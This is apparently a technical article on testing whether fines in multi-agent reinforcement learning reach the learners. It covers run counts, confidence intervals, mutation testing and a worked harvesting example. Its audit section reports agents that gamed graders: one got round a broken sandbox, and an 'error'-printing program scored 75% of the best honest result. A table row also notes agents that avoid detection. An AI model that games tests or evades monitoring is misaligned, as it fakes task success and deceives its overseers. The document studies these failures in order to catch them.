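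Under the growth formula, growth peaks at 3,750 units per round, when half the capacity is left, so an episode of 200 rounds can sustain a harvest of about 750,000 units. But if all five players took the maximum from a stock of 20,000, they would exhaust it in the fourth round, by step 20. A regulator that acts every 500 steps could do nothing about this for most of the time between its actions. Violations would also stop once there was nothing left to take, so a curve of violations alone would make the worst setting look compliant.

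Frequent updates also give the regulator more practice, since it makes 20 decisions in a full episode instead of two. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether frequent rule changes help in themselves or only because they train the regulator better.

### How many training runs a claim needs

Agents in the same run influence each other, so they aren't independent evidence. Köster and colleagues therefore treated each population of 12 as one data point. Thousands of test episodes from one run likewise show precisely what that run learned, but give little evidence of what another run would learn. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), on training language-model agents, handles this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the training runs and then the test items within each run. It used three runs, which can be resampled in only ten different combinations, and it describes the resulting intervals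 as approximate.

Published graphs often show the standard deviation, as Cheang and colleagues' do. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much runs vary, while a 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty about their mean. With ten runs, that interval extends only about 0.7 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so bands of one standard deviation can overlap even if the difference between the means is reliable.

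With few runs, the interval should use the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*,

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation across n runs. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. Using the familiar 1.96 with five runs makes the interval about 30% too narrow.

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times to measure how quickly such intervals shrink as runs are added. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to each side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. They chose ten runs for their main experiments. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. Comparing averages without intervals is even riskier. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that on one Atari benchmark, comparing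 averages from five runs gave false positives more than half the time.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the effect. A common rule is that an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% significance level takes about 16(s/d)² runs per condition, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 10 percentage points for the violation rate, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 16 runs per condition, and a 5-point difference takes about 64. For the field, where a working fine should change behaviour almost completely, the formula gives fewer than two runs, which is too few to estimate the variation. Five would be a sensible minimum, and ten would be safer.

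Paired seeds can reduce these numbers. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same 50 seeds for every variant, took the difference within each pair and computed a bootstrap interval for the average difference. With several learning agents, two runs with the same seed may have little in common soon after the first fine, so pairing may not help much, but it requires no extra computation.

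For a claim that agents reliably learn to comply, the share of runs that end in compliance matters more than the average violation rate. The same paper uses Wilson intervals for such shares. If all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for a new run's chance of success has a lower bound of 92.9%. By the same formula, the lower bound is 72% for ten successes out of ten and 57% for five out of five.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs before averaging. This makes comparisons between algorithms less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide a failing sanction. If agents learned to violate in five of 20 runs, the interquartile mean would leave out all five, so a designer should report every run.

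A dose-response test involves many comparisons, so it needs a correction for them. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. At a significance level of 0.05, comparing eight fines with no fine requires p below about 0.006 for each comparison.

To claim that a sanction has no effect, a study needs a narrow confidence interval as well as a large p-value. If the interval for the change in violation rates runs from −30 to +25 percentage points, the sanction could still be a strong deterrent.

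### Auditing behaviour while training runs

Some faults appear only after agents have learned to exploit them. During the training of Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues audited the 147 environments every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They first found many kinds of fault by observing the agents' behaviour rather than by reviewing code.

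In one case, a sandbox meant to stop submissions from running other programs had never worked. The task was to write a database server in the programming language Rust. The sandbox failed to start, and the grader ran submissions without it. The auditors found out from a "Rust" server that launched one written in Python. Like a fine that is logged but never deducted from the reward, the sandbox was in the code but had no effect on what agents could earn.

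Some of the audits looked for events that should never happen in a session, such as two final results, a result accepted after the end, or a reward that was not a finite number. Forty-eight environments needed an update to stop them from grading repeat submissions. The equivalent rules for a sanction are that each detected violation leads to exactly one fine, that no fine occurs without a violation unless the design allows false alarms, and that no fine arrives after the episode ends.

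The auditors also looked for identical scores across many sessions. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input earned this score, which was 75% of the best honest result. The same check works in the field with a permitted harvest of 2, where half of the violating episodes should return 3 and half should return 0. If they all return 3, the fine is missing.

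Zarov and colleagues recommend metrics on which trivial policies, such as doing nothing or always giving the same answer, score about zero. Compliance rates usually fail this test, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. Calculating the rate only over episodes in which the agent harvests something fixes this.

A punisher's score needs a similar correction. For tasks that involve telling valid inputs from invalid ones, the auditors used Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. For punishment, J is p − q, the same difference that multiplies the fine in the deterrence condition, so a punisher that fines everybody scores zero even though it catches every violator.

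They also warn about false zeros, where an environment fails and returns a score of zero that the learner treats as real. A false zero can reward a violation if it replaces a negative score. If the permitted harvest is 1, a detected violation should return −1. If charging the fine crashed the episode and the code returned 0 instead, the compliance gap would fall from +0.5 to 0. The designer should compare how often episodes fail with and without a violation.

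These audits can raise false alarms, so the auditors confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. The same caution applies to the patterns below, since most have more than one possible cause. The thresholds come from the harvesting field.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs with the sanction on and off match exactly | The fine never reaches the learner | Rewards in the training buffer |
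| Agents violate at the normal fine but not at a very large one | The fine is too small, or only part of it arrives | Dose-response test |
| Agents violate at a very large fine, and stored returns fall steeply | The fine reaches the wrong agents | Scripted run with one violator |
| Agents violate at every fine, and stored returns barely change | The fine is missing, clipped or refunded | Training buffer, then all rewards divided by 10 |
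| Violations stop at a fine near 2.7 | All four agents share the fine | Separate record of each reward component |
| Violations stop at a fine near 3.3 | A 50-step delay, missed violations or false alarms | Fines per violator and per complier, then a different discount factor |
| Agents also comply in logged-only runs | A mark, time-out or other side effect deters them | Runs with each side effect switched off |
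| Violations fall equally with the sanction on and off | Exploration declined or the resource ran out | Violations per opportunity, at fixed exploration |
| Detected violations fall but actual ones don't | Agents avoid detection | Tests with no punisher in sight |
| Violations and permitted harvests fall together | The resource ran out, or the fine puts agents off the task | Resource level, then a smaller fine |
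| The group complies, but a retrained agent gains by violating | The group had not finished learning, or had stopped punishing | How often the frozen agents punish a scripted violator |
| Some runs end in compliance and others in violation | Compliance pays only if enough others comply | Compliance gap for each number of compliers |

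## Planting known faults to see whether the checks catch them

If a sanction passes every check, either it works or the checks are too weak to find the fault. To tell which, a designer can break the sanction on purpose and run the checks again. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They make one small change to a working program, creating a "mutant", and run the tests on it. If a test fails, the mutant is "killed", and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The original program has to pass the same tests, because tests that reject everything would also get a perfect score.

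Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults in ten systems of language-model agents with rules about which agent may use which tool. The agents weren't learning. The best of three ordinary test suites caught 72% of the mutants (the faulty versions) that changed how the agents worked together, but only 56% of those that let an agent make a forbidden call. Deleted restrictions were the hardest to catch, at 19% to 28%. An agent rarely tries something forbidden, so ordinary tests don't show whether anything would stop it. A fourth suite told agents to try each forbidden call and caught every mutant, though the researchers counted only mutants its tests could detect. Tests of a sanction also need a scripted violator, because agents may rarely break the rule on their own.

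### When a difference counts as detection

In most software, one wrong output is enough to reveal a planted fault, but in reinforcement learning, two runs of the same correct code can produce very different agents. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, trained 20 agents for each combination of game, algorithm and fault. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, fault-free agents trained with deep Q-learning averaged a reward of 414, with a standard deviation of 143. If a faulty agent scores 300, the cause may be an unlucky random seed rather than the fault.

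One study compared three definitions of a "kill", meaning that a check detects a planted fault. The first requires the faulty agent to earn less than 90% of the healthy agent's reward in at least 80% of pairs. The second is a statistical test on the two sets of rewards. The third tests whether faulty agents differ from healthy ones by more than healthy ones differ from each other. When the planted fault was random noise added to every reward, the first definition never detected it across six combinations of game and algorithm, the second detected it once, and the third detected it twice.

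The checks may have had little to detect. If the noise averages zero, it changes neither the expected returns nor the best policy. Testers call a mutant that behaves like the original "equivalent", and they don't count it against a test that misses it.

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) train ten pairs of agents, each with one healthy and one faulty agent that share a seed. For each pair, they count successes and failures and apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both agents were equally good. The fault counts as caught if at least half of the pairs differ significantly. Pairs in which the faulty agent did better don't count. That rule suits faults that damage performance, but it could miss a broken sanction, because agents that escape a fine can earn more than agents that comply.

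Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that estimates of a test's error rate can be wrong when the data don't fit the test's assumptions.

Exact comparison avoids most of this statistical work. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted faults where the environment passes its data to the learner, including kinds that users had reported in multi-agent libraries. In 888 of 900 runs, the final network weights differed from those of a fault-free run with the same seed, but checks on the learning curves missed the faults' effects. A difference in weights doesn't show that behaviour got worse, though. Of 255 runs on one task that passed both curve checks, only five scored more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. With 13 fault-free runs to compare against, even those five could have been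 the result of bad seeds.

### Which faults researchers have planted

Mutants are more informative if they resemble mistakes programmers really make. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) went through 761 forum posts and bug reports and found 27 usable faults, which they sorted into 11 types. These concern how the program steps and resets the environment, explores, updates its networks and defines their outputs. Missing exploration came out worst in a survey of 19 practitioners, 63% of whom had met it and considered it both major and hard to fix. The researchers also wrote DRLinter, a tool that looks for these faults in source code. It found the fault in all 15 programs they had broken themselves. In six real programs, it found 75% of the faults, with no false alarms.

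The taxonomy leaves out much of what can go wrong with a sanction. It excludes general programming errors, which include code that fines the wrong agent. Three survey participants raised problems with how people define the task, including its reward function, but the researchers didn't regard these as faults in the program.

Thomas and colleagues built a larger taxonomy from 2,787 posts, and it does cover rewards. One entry is a shaping potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode, the mistake that Grześ analysed. From 48 fault types they derived 15 ways to create mutants and implemented eight. They didn't implement the one closest to a clipped fine, changing the scale of the reward, because it needs separate code for each environment. They also excluded papers on multi-agent learning when they chose which software to study.

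Their experiments show that whether a test catches a fault depends heavily on the situations it covers. In one, they created mutants by cutting short the training of agents that land a simulated spacecraft. Tests from easy starting positions killed none of these mutants, while tests from positions chosen to cause failures killed 70%.

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) presents a tool that monitors training for warning signs. It diagnosed 10 of 12 real faults, and one of the two it missed was a wrongly calculated discounted reward. Its reward checks flag totals that stagnate, fluctuate or stay low, but a fine that never reaches the data agents learn from may cause none of these.

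Finding a fault is only useful if it helps someone to fix it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure this. A language-model coding agent would receive a broken learning agent and a method for explaining its behaviour, and then try to repair it. The score is

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

limited to between 0 and 1, where P is performance after the repair, before it, and without the fault. Two controls would go with each test. In one, the coding agent gets no explanation method, and in the other, it gets a plain description of the fault. Each combination would have at least six runs. The paper presents a design and hypotheses, with no results yet, so it can't show which explanations help.

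One of its planned faults is reward clipping, in a grid with treasures worth 10 and 1 and pits with a penalty of 5. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 would make every treasure worth 1 and cut the pit penalty to 1. This is the closest example to a broken penalty in any of these taxonomies and tools, and it involves a single agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists reward normalisation that hides or rescales safety costs among the bugs worth testing for. But to find out whether a set of checks would catch a broken sanction between agents, a designer has to plant the faults.

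### Five faults in the harvesting field

The results of this constructed example come from reasoning, not training runs. Each episode now has two steps so that it can include all five faults. In the first step, each agent harvests, which yields 0 where harvesting is allowed and 1 from the forbidden patch. It then chooses to stay or leave, which doesn't affect its harvest. In the second step, the environment deducts 3 for each violation it has detected. Each violation has a 0.5 probability of being detected. In the correct version, agents that have left still receive their fines, and the compliance gap without discounting is +0.5.

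Each faulty version still logs its fines correctly:

- **Logged only:** the code never deducts the fine. The gap is −1.
- **Next agent:** the code charges the next agent in the list. The gap is −1.
- **Clipped:** a wrapper limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so the fine counts as 1. The gap is −0.5.
- **Team transfer:** the violator pays 1 to each of its three teammates, but the learner trains every agent on the group's total, where these payments cancel. The gap is −1.
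- **Offender gone:** the code skips fines for agents that have left. The gap is +0.5 if the violator stays and −1 if it leaves.

The designer runs six checks. The interface test comes with the library. The reward check compares the reward the environment gives each agent with the reward the rules require, and the buffer check does the same for stored rewards. The scripted check compares the environment's returns for a violator and a complier, both of which stay for the second step. The paired check trains with the sanction on and off from the same seeds and fails if the runs match exactly. The last check counts violations by fully trained agents.

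| Fault | Interface | Rewards | Buffer | Scripts | Paired runs | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged only | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Next agent | missed | caught | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| Clipped | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| Team transfer | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Offender gone | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
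| **Mutation score** | 0/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |

The correct version passes all six. The entries follow from where each fault acts.

**Interface.** Every version returns valid numbers, so this test catches nothing.

The reward check sets detection to certain, so a violator's second reward should be −3. That reward is 0 if the code only logs the fine, and the −3 appears under the next agent's name if the code fines that agent instead. The check misses clipping, which happens outside the environment. It also misses the team transfer, because the environment returns exactly what the rules require, −3 for the violator and +1 for each teammate. It misses the last fault because the scripted violator doesn't leave.

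The buffer check also catches clipping, because the buffer holds −1 where the designer expects −3. It misses the team transfer because the learner adds up the rewards only after storing them.

Over 100 episodes, the scripted violator's return should be about 50 below the scripted complier's, but the first two faults leave it 100 above. With the other three faults, the environment's own returns still show the expected loss.

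**Paired runs.** The runs with and without fines match when fines are only logged, because the fines never enter an update. They also match in the team transfer, because the payments don't change the group's total. In the other faults, some fines still enter updates, but they go to a neighbour, are reduced, or reach only the agents that stay. The runs then diverge, so the check passes despite the fault.

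For trained agents, violating yields more expected reward than complying in all five versions. This is least obvious when offenders can leave. An agent that leaves half the time faces an expected fine of 0.75 per violation, which is less than the gain of 1 from violating. Training therefore favours violating from the start and teaches violators to leave.

Five of the six checks miss the fine that disappears with the offender. The scripts cover only situations where the fault does no harm, as the easy starting positions did in the spacecraft experiment.

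Counting violations by trained agents catches all five faults on its own, but it is the slowest check and gives the same result for each fault. If the scripted violator leaves after harvesting, two faster checks together also catch all five. The buffer check finds every fault except the team transfer, and a short pair of training runs finds that one.

### Working back from the symptom to the fault

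When trained agents break the rules and the designer doesn't know why, two or three more checks can tell the possible faults apart, because each fault has a different row in the table.

The designer starts with the paired runs. If they match, the fine is either missing or cancels out within the team, and the reward check shows which. If they differ, the designer runs the scripts. If the violator finishes ahead of the complier, the fine is either charged to another agent or too small. The reward check distinguishes these too, because a fine that is only too small still reaches the violator as the rules specify. If the violator finishes behind, as it should, the fault is either clipping, which the buffer check detects, or offenders escaping the fine by leaving, which the designer can detect by running a violator that leaves.

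Average returns would be a poor substitute for counting violations. In the correct version, trained agents comply and each receive 0 from the environment. If the fine is only logged, moves around the team or disappears with the offender, they violate and average +1. They also violate if the fine is charged to the next agent or clipped by the learner, but then they average −0.5. A test that detected faults only by lower returns would miss three of the five.

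Counting violations also needs few runs when the difference is this large. If every faulty run ends in violation and every correct run in compliance, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.03 with four runs of each. With five of each, p = 0.008, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for five faults.

### What a paper should report

A paper that draws conclusions from a sanction should let readers rule out faults like these. They need:

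- **The reward code.** This includes the wrappers and the learner's settings for discounting, clipping, normalisation and common rewards. In the team transfer, the environment's code looks correct on its own.
- **The fines each agent received.** These should come from the training buffer and appear beside the number of violations that the same agent committed.
- **The compliance gap, with the sanction on and off.** The paper should calculate it from the returns that the learner trains on, and state what the other agents were doing and which ways of violating the researchers tried. A gap of +0.5 for violators that stay gives no information about those that leave.
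- **The control runs.** These are runs with the sanction off, with fines that are only logged and with a very large fine. The paper should give the violation rate for every run, and list any faults that the researchers planted and which of their checks missed them.
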